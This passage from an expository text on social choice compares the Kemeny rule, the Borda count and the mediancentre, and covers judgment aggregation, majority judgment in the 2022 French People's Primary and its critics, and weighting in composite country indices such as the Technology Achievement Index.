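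Calling a rule a median or an average means little without specifying the distance it uses. The Borda count and the Kemeny rule both average points that represent rankings and pick the ranking nearest the average, but only the Kemeny rule is Condorcet-consistent.

### Why reinforcement survives

Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that the Kemeny rule is the only rule that meets three conditions, listed in Zwicker's note. First, it must treat all candidates alike. Second, if a majority prefers X to Y, no chosen ranking may put Y directly above X, and if X and Y tie, swapping them in a chosen ranking where they are adjacent must give another chosen ranking. Third, if two groups have chosen rankings in common, the rule must choose exactly those rankings for the combined group.

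The last condition is reinforcement, which no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies when the outcome is a single winner. The two districts in the last section show how Kemeny's rule can satisfy it when the outcome is a ranking. The first district was a perfect cycle, so three Kemeny rankings tie: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The second chooses A, C, B. Both can elect A, but they have no ranking in common, so reinforcement doesn't apply to the combined electorate, which chooses C, A, B.

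If the same ranking wins in two districts, it must also win overall, because disagreements add up across districts and a ranking with the fewest in each has the fewest in total.

The rule satisfies participation in a similar way if voters judge a result by its number of disagreements with their own ranking. The old result has the fewest total disagreements with the existing voters, so when a new voter joins, the rule can switch to another ranking only if that ranking has at least as few disagreements with the new voter. Voting therefore never makes the result less like the voter's own ranking. It can still put a worse candidate at the top, so someone who cares only about the winner can be worse off by voting.

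### Weights on strings

One can also keep the points in Zwicker's procedure but replace their average with the mediancentre, the position with the smallest sum of unsquared straight-line distances to them. On a single line, this is the ordinary median. Zwicker was looking for a rule harder to manipulate, since a voter who knows the other votes and can put a point anywhere can move the average wherever they like.

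*Voting with rubber bands, weights, and strings* (Cervone, Dai and colleagues, 2012) applies the mediancentre to the Borda hexagon and uses two machines to explain how it differs from the average. In the first, a rubber band runs from each voter's corner to a ring that can move freely. A band pulls harder the more it stretches, so voters farther from the ring have more pull, and the ring comes to rest at the average. In the second, strings with equal weights replace the bands, so every voter pulls equally hard at any distance and the ring stops at the mediancentre. The winning ranking is the corner nearest to the ring.

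Suppose 3 voters rank the candidates C, A, B and 5 rank them B, C, A. Under the Borda count, C wins with 11 points, against 10 for B and 3 for A. The mediancentre, the point with the smallest total distance to the voters' rankings, lies on the corner B, C, A, so B wins. Moving away from that corner would add the full distance moved for each of the five voters there and save at most that distance for each of the other three. Whenever more than half the voters submit the same ranking, that ranking wins, whatever the others do. Location theorists, who use the same point to site facilities, call this Witzgall's majority rule, and *Breakdown points of Fermat-Weber problems under gauge distances* (2023) connects it to the median's resistance to outliers.

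### Fifteen ballots, changed one at a time

Union College's *Crossing Boundaries* (2011), part of an online companion to the paper, compares the two rules on 15 ballots. At the start, 6 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 3 rank them C, A, B, and 6 rank them B, A, C. The last six then switch one by one to B, C, A, which moves A from second place to last. A beats B by 9 to 6 throughout.

| Ballots changed | A against C | Borda points for A | Borda points for B | Borda winner | Mediancentre winner |
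|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 to 3 | 21 | 18 | A | A |
| 2 | 10 to 5 | 19 | 18 | A | A |
| 3 | 9 to 6 | 18 | 18 | A and B tie | A |
| 4 | 8 to 7 | 17 | 18 | B | A |
| 5 | 7 to 8 | 16 | 18 | B | A |
| 6 | 6 to 9 | 15 | 18 | B | B |

A is the Condorcet winner until the fifth change, which creates a cycle. The Borda count has dropped A by then, but the mediancentre keeps A until the sixth change. Each change lowers A's Borda score by one point, however the others have voted. Under the mediancentre, a change only alters the direction of one voter's pull on the ring, and the effect depends on where the ring is.

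If the six voters really prefer A to C, their new ballots are false and help B. Under the Borda count, two of the six false ballots are successful manipulations, because the third produces a tie and the fourth breaks it. Under the mediancentre, only the sixth succeeds, but it changes the result directly from A to B.

After three changes, A and B have equal numbers of first, second and third places, so they tie under every scoring rule. Cervone and colleagues note that the other scoring rules, except plurality voting, also allow two manipulations that involve the tie. Under plurality, A and B tie at six first places in every row, and none of the lies works because none changes a first place. Counting only successful lies would make plurality look best here, although it never picks a single winner.

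### Ties and majorities

Cervone and colleagues report that the mediancentre version produces many fewer ties than the Borda count and is somewhat more resistant to manipulation. They also call it highly majoritarian, which a count for 11 voters illustrates. These voters can fill in their ballots in 4,368 ways, ignoring who cast which ballot. According to Union College's *Voting with Rubber Bands, Weights, and Strings* (2010), the mediancentre lies exactly on each of the six rankings in 359 of these, so it lies on one of the rankings in about half of all cases.

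In 252 of every 359 cases, at least six voters share the ranking. In the other 107, the supporters are a minority, but the remaining voters pull in such different directions that they cannot move the ring. So in about 35% of the possible profiles, a majority submits identical ballots and no one else can affect the result. This percentage is based on all profiles being equally likely, and identical ballots may be more or less common in real elections.

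A rule that favors majorities this much can still fail to elect the Condorcet winner. On Condorcet's 81 ballots, the Kemeny rule elects A, but the mediancentre elects B, as the Borda count does. Union College's *Irresolute OWM Failure* (2011) gives a smaller example with 7 voters. One voter ranks the candidates ABC, one ACB, three CAB, and two BAC. A beats B by 5 to 2 and C by 4 to 3, and also wins the Borda count, with 9 points to 7 for C and 5 for B. The mediancentre elects C, because the three voters who put C first all pull it in the same direction, while the other four pull it in three different directions.

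In the same example, if the voter who ranks the candidates A, C, B submits the reverse ranking B, C, A, all three candidates tie. With alphabetical tie-breaking, A then wins, so this voter gets their favourite by ranking it last. This violates one-way monotonicity, which the Borda count satisfies.

Reinforcement fails as well, even for whole rankings. Union College's *Cross Tie* (2011) combines two groups that each produce a tie between A and C. In the first, 5 voters rank A > B > C, 5 rank C > A > B, 2 rank A > C > B, and 2 rank C > B > A. In the second, 3 voters rank A > C > B, 3 rank C > A > B, 1 ranks B > C > A, and 1 ranks B > A > C. When all 22 vote together, C wins alone.

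This could not happen with an average. The average of two groups combined lies on the straight line between their separate averages, so if both averages are on the border between two rankings, the combined average is too. The mediancentre of the combined group can lie off the line between the two groups' mediancentres.

### Resisting by never changing

These results make it hard to say which version of the Borda count is better. Zwicker (2010), in *Manipulability, Decisiveness, and Responsiveness in Voting Rules*, argues that many comparisons of voting rules use too little information. Researchers often estimate how frequently a rule suffers from some paradox or lets a voter gain by lying. But when one ballot changes, the result can change appropriately, change inappropriately, or stay the same. A rule that hardly ever changes its result will therefore score well on such tests even if it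 is not a good rule.

The extreme case is the rule from the last section that elects every candidate with at least one first place. Unless someone breaks the ties, it is nearly useless for choosing a single winner. A less obvious example is Copeland's rule, which resists manipulation better than the Borda count when there are three candidates but also ties much more often. Zwicker therefore wants researchers to judge resistance to manipulation together with decisiveness (how rarely a rule ties) and positive responsiveness, though he does not know how much weight each deserves.

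By this standard, the mediancentre version does better than Copeland's rule, since its resistance to manipulation does not come from ties. *A voting rule based on the spatial median* (Zwicker, 2007) had already contrasted it with rules that resist manipulation "only because they waffle". But some of its resistance comes from not responding to ballots. When a majority submits identical ballots, the other voters cannot manipulate the result because no ballot they submit can change it.

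### Yes-or-no questions that depend on each other

The Kemeny rule treats a ranking as a set of answers to yes-or-no questions about pairs, where some combinations of answers are impossible. Many group decisions have this form. Suppose seven judges must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable. Liability requires both a valid contract and a breach. Three judges answer yes to all three questions. Two think the contract was valid but not broken, and two think it was broken but not valid, so these four reject liability.

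Majorities of 5 to 2 hold that the contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, but a majority of 4 to 3 rejects liability, so the majority answers are inconsistent. Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, propose choosing the consistent set of answers with the most votes in total. That set also has the fewest disagreements with the voters. For rankings, this method is the Kemeny rule.

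| Valid | Broken | Liable | Votes in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 |
| Yes | No | No | 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 + 5 + 4 = 11 |
| No | No | No | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 |

The median rule finds the defendant liable. It can also weight questions differently. If liability has more than three times the weight of each other question, the verdict reverses, and the second and third rows tie. The theory does not determine the weights, and a court might reasonably care more about its verdict than about its reasons, or the reverse.

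Nehring and Pivato derive the rule from three conditions. The first, supermajority efficiency, says that a group must not adopt one set of answers if, for every size of majority, another set agrees with at least as many majorities of that size or larger, and for some size agrees with more. In the example, the first row agrees with two majorities of five, while the second agrees with one majority of five and one of four, so the second cannot win. This condition must also hold when the group makes several decisions of the same kind and counts the majorities across all of them. The second condition, continuity, prevents a tiny group from overturning the choice of a very large one unless the large group was close to a tie.

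These two conditions still allow a rule to give large majorities extra weight, for example by cubing each margin before adding. The third condition, reinforcement, requires the rule to count every vote equally, so only the median rule meets all three conditions.

Nehring and Pivato find reinforcement convincing when a group seeks a compromise, but less so when it weighs evidence. Two groups may adopt the same answers overall even though one is unanimous on a question and the other is nearly split. Together they have a large majority on that question but not unanimity, and an observer could reasonably draw a different conclusion from that. A condition about responsiveness can replace reinforcement. Roughly, if a change of opinion in one part of the group shifts the balance from one set of answers to another, the same change must shift it in the same direction whatever the rest of the group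 thinks.

The average also has a counterpart here, the mean rule. Duddy, Piggins and Zwicker (2014), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, imagine teachers who divide students into a higher and a lower group, neither of which may be empty. Four teachers put students 1 and 2 in the higher group, three choose students 2 and 3, and three choose students 1 and 3. The students get 7, 7 and 6 votes, so majority voting would put all of them in the higher group. The mean rule puts a student there only if they have more votes than the average student. The average is 6.67, so students 1 and 2 go into the higher group. The median rule gives the same division, since it overrules the smallest majority, the one for student 3.

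The mean and median rules can produce different rankings. With three candidates, the answers to "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A" cannot all be yes or all be no, just as the students cannot all be in one group. The mean rule then gives the Borda result and the median rule gives the Kemeny ranking. On the 11 ballots in the cycle, the three questions get 7, 9 and 6 yes votes, an average of 7.33. Only "B above C" gets more than the average, so the mean rule produces B, A, C. This ranking agrees with only one of the three majorities, "B above C", while the Kemeny ranking A, B, C agrees with both "B above C" and "A above B". The mean rule therefore violates supermajority efficiency.

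In return, the mean rule satisfies reinforcement on each question separately. Duddy and colleagues prove that it is the only rule that has this property, treats the questions alike, agrees with the voter when there is only one, and declares a tie on every question when the voters are evenly split on all of them. They adapted these conditions from Young's 1974 characterization of the Borda count.

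The median rule satisfies reinforcement only for complete sets of answers. Suppose nine more teachers join the ten. Five put only student 2 in the higher group, and four put students 2 and 3 there. Student 3 has 4 of these 9 votes, so both rules place student 3 in the lower group, as they did among the first ten. In the combined staff of 19, students 1, 2 and 3 have 7, 16 and 10 votes. The median rule moves student 3 into the higher group, because 10 is a majority. The mean rule keeps student 3 in the lower group, because 10 is below the average of 11.

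## Grading candidates in the French People's Primary of 2022

A ranking shows which candidates a voter prefers, but not whether the voter thinks any of them is good. Voters can report this by grading every candidate. The group can then elect the candidate with the highest median or average grade. In January 2022, nearly 400,000 supporters of the French left graded seven possible presidential candidates, and the candidate with the highest median grade won.

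Independent activists organized the People's Primary. Earlier French primaries had each picked one party's candidate, but La Vie des idées (2022) describes this one as an attempt to overcome the divisions between parties. Three of the best-known people on the ballot had refused to take part: the Green Yannick Jadot, the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon and the Socialist mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo. Voters graded each person on how good they would be at winning the presidential election for ecology and social justice. Daily Kos' *Christiane Taubira and her supporters celebrate following her victory* lists the five French grades, roughly "very good", "good", "fairly good", "acceptable" and "insufficient".

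Of the 466,895 people who registered, 392,738 (84%) voted. The organizers could not check identities, so someone with several email addresses could have registered more than once.

### The grades

The table shows the percentage of voters who gave each grade. For the averages, "very good" counts as 4 points, "good" as 3, and so on down to 0 for "insufficient".

| Candidate | Very good | Good | Fairly good | Acceptable | Insufficient | Published result | Average |
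|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiane Taubira | 49.41 | 18.01 | 11.68 | 7.91 | 12.99 | Good + | 2.83 |
| Yannick Jadot | 21.57 | 23.11 | 20.57 | 15.54 | 19.21 | Fairly good + | 2.12 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 20.49 | 15.33 | 16.73 | 18.29 | 29.16 | Fairly good − | 1.80 |
| Pierre Larrouturou | 13.37 | 14.53 | 19.42 | 18.11 | 34.58 | Acceptable + | 1.54 |
| Anne Hidalgo | 6.33 | 13.35 | 20.70 | 23.80 | 35.81 | Acceptable + | 1.31 |
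| Charlotte Marchandise | 3.41 | 8.93 | 19.59 | 21.87 | 46.20 | Acceptable − | 1.01 |
| Anna Agueb-Porterie | 2.86 | 7.34 | 18.19 | 21.05 | 50.56 | Insufficient | 0.91 |

Slightly less than half the voters graded Taubira, a former justice minister, "very good", and 67.42% graded her "good" or better, so her median grade was "good". About 2,300 more top grades would have raised it to "very good".

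Jadot and Mélenchon both have a median grade of "fairly good". The rule breaks such ties by removing one median grade from each tied candidate and recalculating the medians, repeating this until they differ. Once it has removed "fairly good" grades equal to 5.1% of the votes, Mélenchon's median drops to "acceptable", because the 47.45% of voters who graded him below "fairly good" now account for half of his remaining grades. Jadot's median would change only after 10.6% had been removed, and it would rise to "good", so he finishes ahead.

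With this many voters, each candidate's score can be found by a shortcut. If more voters graded the candidate above the candidate's median grade than below it, the score is the share of voters who graded above, with a plus sign. Otherwise it is the share who graded below, with a minus sign. Jadot scores +44.7 and Mélenchon −47.5. Among the three candidates with a median of acceptable, Larrouturou scores +47.3, Hidalgo +40.4 and Marchandise −46.2.

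The averages put all seven candidates in the same order, whatever points each grade is worth, as long as a better grade is worth more. This is because Taubira has a larger share than Jadot of very good grades, of grades of good or better, of fairly good or better, and of acceptable or better. The same holds between every candidate and the next one down.

The size of the leads depends on how many points each grade earns. If only "very good" earned a point, Jadot would lead Mélenchon by 1.1% of the scale, and 4,200 voters could have reversed their order. If every grade from "fairly good" upwards earned one point, he would lead by 12.7%, and reversing the order would have taken 49,900 voters. Taubira's lead over Jadot can range from 6.2% to 27.8% of the scale.

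The next table gives the smallest number of voters who could have reversed the order of each pair of neighbouring candidates by changing one grade each. The averages use the points from 4 to 0.

| Reversal | Voters needed, medians | Voters needed, averages |
|---|---|---|
| Jadot overtakes Taubira | 89,300 | 69,400 |
| Mélenchon overtakes Jadot | 34,800 | 32,000 |
| Larrouturou overtakes Mélenchon | 20,500 | 25,200 |
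| Hidalgo overtakes Larrouturou | 25,000 | 23,000 |
| Marchandise overtakes Hidalgo | 33,200 | 28,600 |
| Agueb-Porterie overtakes Marchandise | 17,100 | 10,400 |

The figures for the average assume the largest possible change, such as lowering Taubira from very good to insufficient. If each voter moved a grade by only one step, 277,500 voters would be needed to put Jadot ahead on averages. On medians, 89,300 would still be enough, provided they all moved a grade across the line between good and fairly good.

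The clear result did not unite the left. The Irish Times' *'Popular primary' does nothing to mitigate shambles on French left* reported that Taubira's rivals refused to support her, and that a poll of the general electorate put her level with Jadot at 5%, behind Mélenchon at 10%. She withdrew in March with 181 of the 500 endorsements a candidate needs to run, and the primary's organizers backed Mélenchon.

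### The case for grades

The primary used majority judgment, which the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed in 2007. The main alternative is score voting, also called range voting, in which voters give each candidate a number and the highest average wins.

*Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) starts from the idea that an election should measure how much support each candidate has. Balinski and Laraki think ordinary ballots do this badly. In the first round of the 2002 French presidential election, Jacques Chirac got 19.88% of the votes, Jean-Marie Le Pen 16.86% and Lionel Jospin 16.18%, which eliminated Jospin. Chirac then won the run-off against the far-right Le Pen with 82.2%, but that share was a poor measure of how many people wanted him as president.

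Rankings also omit information about voters' opinions. In an experiment alongside the 2007 presidential election, 1,733 voters in the town of Orsay graded the 12 candidates. Almost a quarter gave the centrist François Bayrou and the Socialist Ségolène Royal the same grade, and about half of these gave both their highest grade. A strict ranking would have forced them to invent a preference, and even a ranking with ties would not show whether they thought the two were excellent or just the least bad.

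Grades also avoid two problems with rankings. Each candidate's median depends only on that candidate's own grades, so the medians cannot form a cycle, and a new candidate cannot change the order of the others as long as voters would give the same grades whoever else was standing. Jennings (2010), in *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions*, doubts that voters will ever fully grade this way, though he thinks it is the right goal. Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, adds that nobody can verify whether all voters mean the same thing by a word like "acceptable".

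### Exaggerated grades

Balinski and Laraki's other main argument is that medians discourage exaggeration. If everyone who graded Jadot good had exaggerated and graded him very good, his average would have risen from 2.12 to 2.35, but his median and tie-break score would have stayed the same, because these voters were already above the median. For a single candidate, the median is strategy-proof for the same reason as on a line of numbers.

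In an election, however, voters care who wins, and they can change the grades of several candidates. A voter who graded Jadot very good and Taubira good could have helped him further by lowering her grade to insufficient. If the voter had already graded her acceptable, no change of grades could have helped him further.

*On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment" median-based range-like voting scheme*, a critique by a supporter of score voting, estimates that about half the voters in a close two-way race can move a median by exaggerating their grades. Exaggerating in favour of their preferred candidate never helps the other one, so voters who don't know where the medians will fall may as well do it. Once some voters have moved the medians, others can move them further.

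Balinski and Laraki answer that voters are most tempted to exaggerate when a pair of candidates is polarized, meaning that the higher a voter grades one, the lower that voter grades the other. They prove that exaggeration gains nothing in that case. The primary can't settle how much this matters in practice, because nobody knows what the voters' honest grades would have been.

### Ninety-nine voters

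Rob Lanphier published the best-known objection to median grades in 1998, before majority judgment existed. In a simplified version, 99 voters grade two candidates from 0 to 100.

| Voters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 100 | 52 |
| 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 49 | 49 | 0 |
| Median | 50 | 51 |
| Average | 74.25 | 26.25 |

B wins with a median grade of 51 to A's 50, although 98 of the 99 voters prefer A. Since A is the Condorcet winner, no rule that elects the candidate with the highest median grade is Condorcet-consistent.

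The problem comes from taking a median for each candidate separately. If each voter's gain from electing A instead of B is the difference between the two grades, 98 voters gain 48 or 49 points and one loses a point. The median gain is 48, but the difference between the medians is −1. Averages don't have this problem, because the difference between two averages always equals the average difference, which is also 48 here.

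A single voter could also have changed the result. If one of the 49 voters who gave B 52 had given 0 instead, B's median would have dropped from 51 to 0. If one of the last 49 had given A 52 instead of 49, A would have won by 52 to 51.

Score voting is not Condorcet-consistent either. Suppose three friends are choosing a pizza and grade the toppings from 0 to 9. Two of them give pepperoni 9 and mushrooms 8, and the third, who cannot eat pepperoni, gives pepperoni 0 and mushrooms 9. Mushrooms win on averages by 8.3 to 6, although two of the three prefer pepperoni, which wins on medians. Many people would think the average gives the right result here, because the third friend has much more at stake. In Lanphier's example, the median lets one person with a weak preference prevail over 98 people with strong preferences.

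Laslier gives a less artificial example, which he credits to Warren Smith and which is loosely based on the American presidential election of 2000. The grades run from 0 to 20.

| Voters | Gore | Nader | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 3% | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 48% | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Median | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 10.9 | 3.5 | 9.6 |

Nader wins on medians, although 97% of voters prefer Gore to him. The median doesn't reflect how much Gore's supporters like Gore or how little Bush's supporters like Nader. Nader wins because Gore's supporters rate Nader slightly higher than Nader's supporters rate Gore.

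### The defenders' reply

Balinski and Laraki accept that majority judgment is not Condorcet-consistent but think majority rule is at fault. One candidate's grades dominate another's if, for every grade, at least as many voters give that grade or better to the first candidate as give it to the second, and for some grade more do. Majority rule can elect a dominated candidate, which they consider a worse failure than rejecting a Condorcet winner.

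Renard (2023) points out in *Faut-il se méfier du jugement majoritaire ?* that the organizers of the People's Primary published the totals for each grade but not the individual ballots. Working from estimated totals, he constructed one set of ballots in which 54% of voters prefer Jadot to Taubira, and another in which 51% prefer Mélenchon to her.

Jadot's best possible result against Taubira is slightly worse under the published totals than under Renard's estimates. At most, 50.6% of voters could have preferred him to Taubira, with 45.9% preferring her and the rest grading them equally. That would have required everyone who gave Taubira less than the top grade to grade Jadot higher. If voters' grades for the two had been unrelated, 54% would have preferred Taubira and 25% Jadot. Taubira therefore probably had a majority over Jadot, but only the ballots could prove it. If Jadot did beat her,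 he did so even though her grades dominate his. Renard wants organizers to publish the anonymized ballots, which would at least show whether the grades and the majority favored the same candidate.

Domination cannot justify the result with 99 voters, however, because neither candidate's grades dominate the other's. B has the higher middle grade, but most of A's other grades are higher than B's.

A second reply is that majority judgment always agrees with majority rule on polarized pairs, where there is no room for consensus. It is the only rule based on grades that does so while meeting conditions modelled on those in May's theorem. Lanphier's voters are not polarized, since those who like A most also like B most. Renard objects that real voters often like both candidates or reject both, and the Orsay ballots support him.

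The political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether a minority with strong feelings should be able to defeat an indifferent majority. Majority judgment sometimes allows this, and Balinski and Laraki present it as an answer to Dahl's question. Laslier replies that this defense doesn't apply to the example, because there the majority has the strong feelings. He argues that using the median just means finding the half of the voters who are easiest to satisfy and disregarding the rest.

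### Breaking ties without jumps

With only five or seven grades, several candidates often share a median, so the ranking depends much on the tie-break. *Tie-breaking the Highest Median* (Fabre, 2020) compares majority judgment with three alternatives, all of which use the share of voters above the median grade, p, and the share below it, q. The "typical judgment" ranks tied candidates by p − q, the "central judgment" divides this difference by p + q, and the "usual judgment" divides it by the share of voters who gave the median grade. Jennings had proposed the usual judgment in 2010, with an extra factor of two that doesn't affect the order.

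Majority judgment uses only the larger of the two shares, so it jumps when p and q are nearly equal. Jennings gives an example with 100 voters and five candidates who have the same median grade.

| Candidate | Above | Below | Majority judgment | Typical | Central | Usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 40 | +41 | +1 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| B | 30 | 20 | +30 | +10 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| C | 12 | 7 | +12 | +5 | +0.26 | +0.06 |
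| D | 7 | 12 | −12 | −5 | −0.26 | −0.06 |
| E | 20 | 30 | −30 | −10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| A after one voter changes a grade | 40 | 41 | −41 | −1 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

When one voter lowers A's grade from above the median to below it, A falls from first place to last under majority judgment. A stays third under the other three rules.

The typical and central judgments have a weakness of their own where a candidate's median changes from one grade to the next. Suppose 40 voters grade a candidate excellent, 11 good, 9 fair and 40 poor. The median is good, and p − q is −9. If one voter switches from good to fair, the median, taking the lower of the two middle grades, becomes fair and p − q becomes +10. This moves the candidate from near the middle of the "good" candidates to well above the middle of the "fair" ones, and from first place to fifth in Jennings's example.

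Under the usual judgment, a candidate's score varies continuously from one grade to the next. It depends on the share of voters who gave the median grade that must be added to those who gave a higher one to reach half the electorate. A candidate is close to dropping to the grade below when that share is nearly 100%, and close to rising to the grade above when it is nearly zero.

The choice of tie-break made no difference in the primary, because all four rules respect domination. However, Hidalgo's score under majority judgment was fairly close to a jump. If 9,000 voters had moved her from fairly good or better to insufficient, her score would have gone from +38 to −38, though she would have stayed fifth.

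Jumps could matter more in ordinary left–right politics, where Laslier thinks majority judgment performs badly. Suppose 1,000 voters belong to seven camps on a line, with 158 in each of three left-wing camps, 55 in the centre and 157 in each of three right-wing camps. Each camp has a candidate, whom its voters grade excellent, and they lower the grade by one for each step away from their camp. The centre candidate is the Condorcet winner, but majority judgment elects the middle candidate of the left, whom 474 voters grade above the median and 471 below. If one voter in each left-wing camp moves to a right-wing camp, the middle candidate of the right wins. Under the usual judgment, the same change only shifts the win from the centre-left candidate to the centre-right one. The usual judgment doesn't elect the Condorcet winner either, but it gives the three central candidates almost equal scores.

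Jennings is cautious about the benefit of smoother rules. Under majority judgment, a small change in the smaller of the two shares has no effect, so fewer voters have a reason to exaggerate. Under the usual judgment, a small change in the shares can still change a polarizing candidate's score a lot, because the rule divides by the share of median grades, which is small for such candidates.

### The linear median

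Jennings also proposes a modified median, called the linear median. With grades from 0 to 100, a candidate's linear median is the largest number x for which at least x% of voters gave the candidate x or more. This is a median with evenly spaced phantom votes, so it gives the result that strategic voters would produce under the average rule when dividing tax money.

With n voters, one voter can therefore move the linear median by at most 1/n of the scale, and Jennings proves that no other strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike and respects unanimity has such a low limit. If six voters give 90 and five give 10, the median is 90 and the linear median is 54.5. If a twelfth voter gives 10, the median (again taken as the lower of the two middle grades) falls to 10, but the linear median falls only to 50. This smaller effect makes an extra ballot less likely to hurt the voter who casts it,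 though it still can.

The linear median also fails on Lanphier's example. Fifty of the 99 voters, or 50.5%, give A at least 50 and B at least 51. Fewer than half the voters give A more than 50, so A's linear median is 50. B's is 50.5, so B wins again. Smoothing limits how much one voter can change a candidate's result, but the rule still summarizes each candidate separately and ignores most of the distance between the grades.

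The linear median also needs numerical grades, unlike majority judgment, which only needs grades in order. If the grades in the primary count as 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0, Taubira's linear median is 67.4, but Jadot and Mélenchon tie at 50. They tie because, for each of them, more than half the voters gave at least 50 and fewer than half gave more. Jadot's average is 53 and Mélenchon's is 45. Jennings recommends asking voters for a number from 0 to 100, although he worries that Americans would treat it like a school mark, where 75 is acceptable and 50 is a fail.

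## Ranking countries by weighted indicators

An index that ranks countries resembles a graded election in which the indicators are the voters and the countries are the candidates. Every country gets a score on each indicator, such as patents per head or years of schooling, and the index combines the scores into one ranking. The index's designers choose a weight for each indicator, whereas the weights applied to companies in the oil consortium and to moral theories in MacAskill's proposal.

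Most designers rescale the indicators to a common range and take the weighted average. The alternative is to compare countries two at a time and give each one the total weight of the indicators on which it scores higher.

### Two countries and three indicators

| | Indicator 1 (weight 0.4) | Indicator 2 (weight 0.3) | Indicator 3 (weight 0.3) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 50 | 50 | 66 |
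| Country B | 40 | 55 | 55 | 49 |

A's score minus B's is +50, −5 and −5 on the three indicators. The weighted average of these differences is +17, so A ranks higher on the average. But B scores higher on the second and third indicators, which have 0.6 of the weight, so the weighted median is −5 and B wins the pairwise comparison. The two rules disagree for the same reason as the Borda count and majority voting did on Condorcet's ballots.

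Suppose the first indicator has weight w and the other two share the rest equally. A's lead on the average is then 50w − 5(1 − w), or 55w − 5, which is positive when w is more than 1/11. In the pairwise comparison, A wins only if w is more than 1/2. The two rules therefore rank the countries in opposite orders for every weight between 1/11 and 1/2.

The average's threshold depends on the scores. If A scored 50 on the first indicator instead of 90, that indicator would need a weight of more than 1/3 for A to stay ahead. The pairwise threshold would still be 1/2.

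### The Technology Achievement Index

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission, applies both rules to the Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations Development Programme published in 2001. The index's eight indicators are patents, royalties from abroad, internet hosts, the share of high- and medium-technology products in exports, telephone lines, electricity consumption, years of schooling and university enrolment in science and engineering. The handbook ranks 23 countries and gives every indicator a weight of 1/8. Its pairwise rule is the Kemeny rule, with the indicators' weights in place of numbers of voters.

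The table shows the top three and every country whose rank differs by at least two places.

| Country | Rank by weighted average | Rank by pairwise rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 |
| Sweden | 3 | 2 |
| Korea | 5 | 9 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 5 |
| Singapore | 8 | 12 |
| Canada | 9 | 11 |
| Germany | 11 | 7 |
| Norway | 12 | 6 |
| Belgium | 14 | 17 |
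| France | 17 | 14 |

Korea drops because its greatest strength is a large lead on one indicator, patents. It had 779 per million people, behind only Japan, while the United States came third with 289. Korea also had the fewest internet hosts of the 23 countries and very low royalties. In an average, the patents make up for much of this. In a pairwise comparison with the United States, Korea's lead of 490 patents counts the same as a lead of one.

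Norway, by contrast, came first on telephones and electricity and second on internet hosts and schooling, so indicators with at least half the weight place it ahead of every country except Finland and the United States. The published ranking puts it directly below Japan and the United Kingdom, but on the handbook's own data it beats each of them by five indicators to three. Moving it up two places would therefore agree with more of the pairwise comparisons. The search for the best order may have stopped too early, since 23 countries can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10²² ways.

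Small differences can also decide a comparison. Sweden beats Finland by five indicators to three, and one of the five is telephones, where Sweden had about 1,250 lines per 1,000 people and Finland about 1,200. Finland had 60% more internet hosts per person and a much higher share of students in science and engineering, and it ranks above Sweden on the average.

### Exchange rates and votes

In a weighted average, the weights determine how much a country must gain on one indicator to make up for a loss on another. With weights of 0.4 and 0.3, a country that loses three points on the first indicator can make up for it by gaining four on the second. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, derive the general rule that a one-unit loss on one indicator is offset by a gain on another equal to the first indicator's weight divided by the second's. This rate is the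 same for every country, whatever its scores.

A trade-off rate between two indicators makes sense only with their units. In Munda and Nardo's example, designers of a sustainability index decide that one percentage point of protected species is worth €100 million of GDP. If they switch to GDP per head, they have to restate the rate, here as €100 per head, and change the weights. Rescaling the indicators doesn't avoid this, because €100 million is 0.1% of the highest GDP in the example, while €100 per head is about 0.3% of the highest GDP per head.

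The example with countries A and B shows how this can change a ranking. Suppose the scores are percentages of the highest value any country has reached, and a new country joins with seven times the old maximum on the first indicator. A's score on that indicator falls from 90 to 12.9 and B's from 40 to 5.7. With the same weights, B now leads on the average by 35.3 to 35.1, although neither country's performance has changed. The pairwise comparison still favors B, with 0.6 of the weight.

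Designers, however, usually give more weight to the indicators they consider more important, and Munda and Nardo argue that importance does not depend on units. Someone who thinks protected species matter more than income thinks so whether the statistics give income in total or per head. Pairwise comparison suits this view because each weight counts as a number of votes and the rule uses only the order of the scores. Munda and Nardo conclude that anyone who wants weights to express importance has to use a Condorcet-consistent rule.

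According to Munda and Nardo, designers who prefer the average have only one consistent way to set the weights. The designers imagine two countries that differ on only two indicators and adjust one score until they consider the countries equally good. With N indicators, N − 1 such judgments and the condition that the weights add up to 1 determine all the weights. Munda and Nardo admit that this is much harder than rating the importance of each indicator, and think this is probably why hardly anyone does it.

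The same weight can have different effects under different rules, as the index's telephone and electricity indicators show. The OECD handbook found that when both are left out, 18 of the 23 countries keep their place in the ranking by average and the others move by at most two places. The index uses logarithms for these two indicators, and on that scale the leading countries are close together. Under the pairwise rule, the two indicators have a quarter of the votes. Without them, Norway would tie with the United Kingdom instead of beating it, because each country would lead on three indicators.

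### Objections to counting votes

Votes do not express importance very well either. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, any two indicators outweigh the third, so the first has no more influence than the others when two countries are compared without ties. The companies with 5% and 7% of the oil consortium were in the same position. An indicator with more than half the weight decides every comparison alone, so the handbook advises against giving any indicator that much. The exact weights matter only when the pairwise results form a cycle, because they then determine which results the Kemeny rule overrules.

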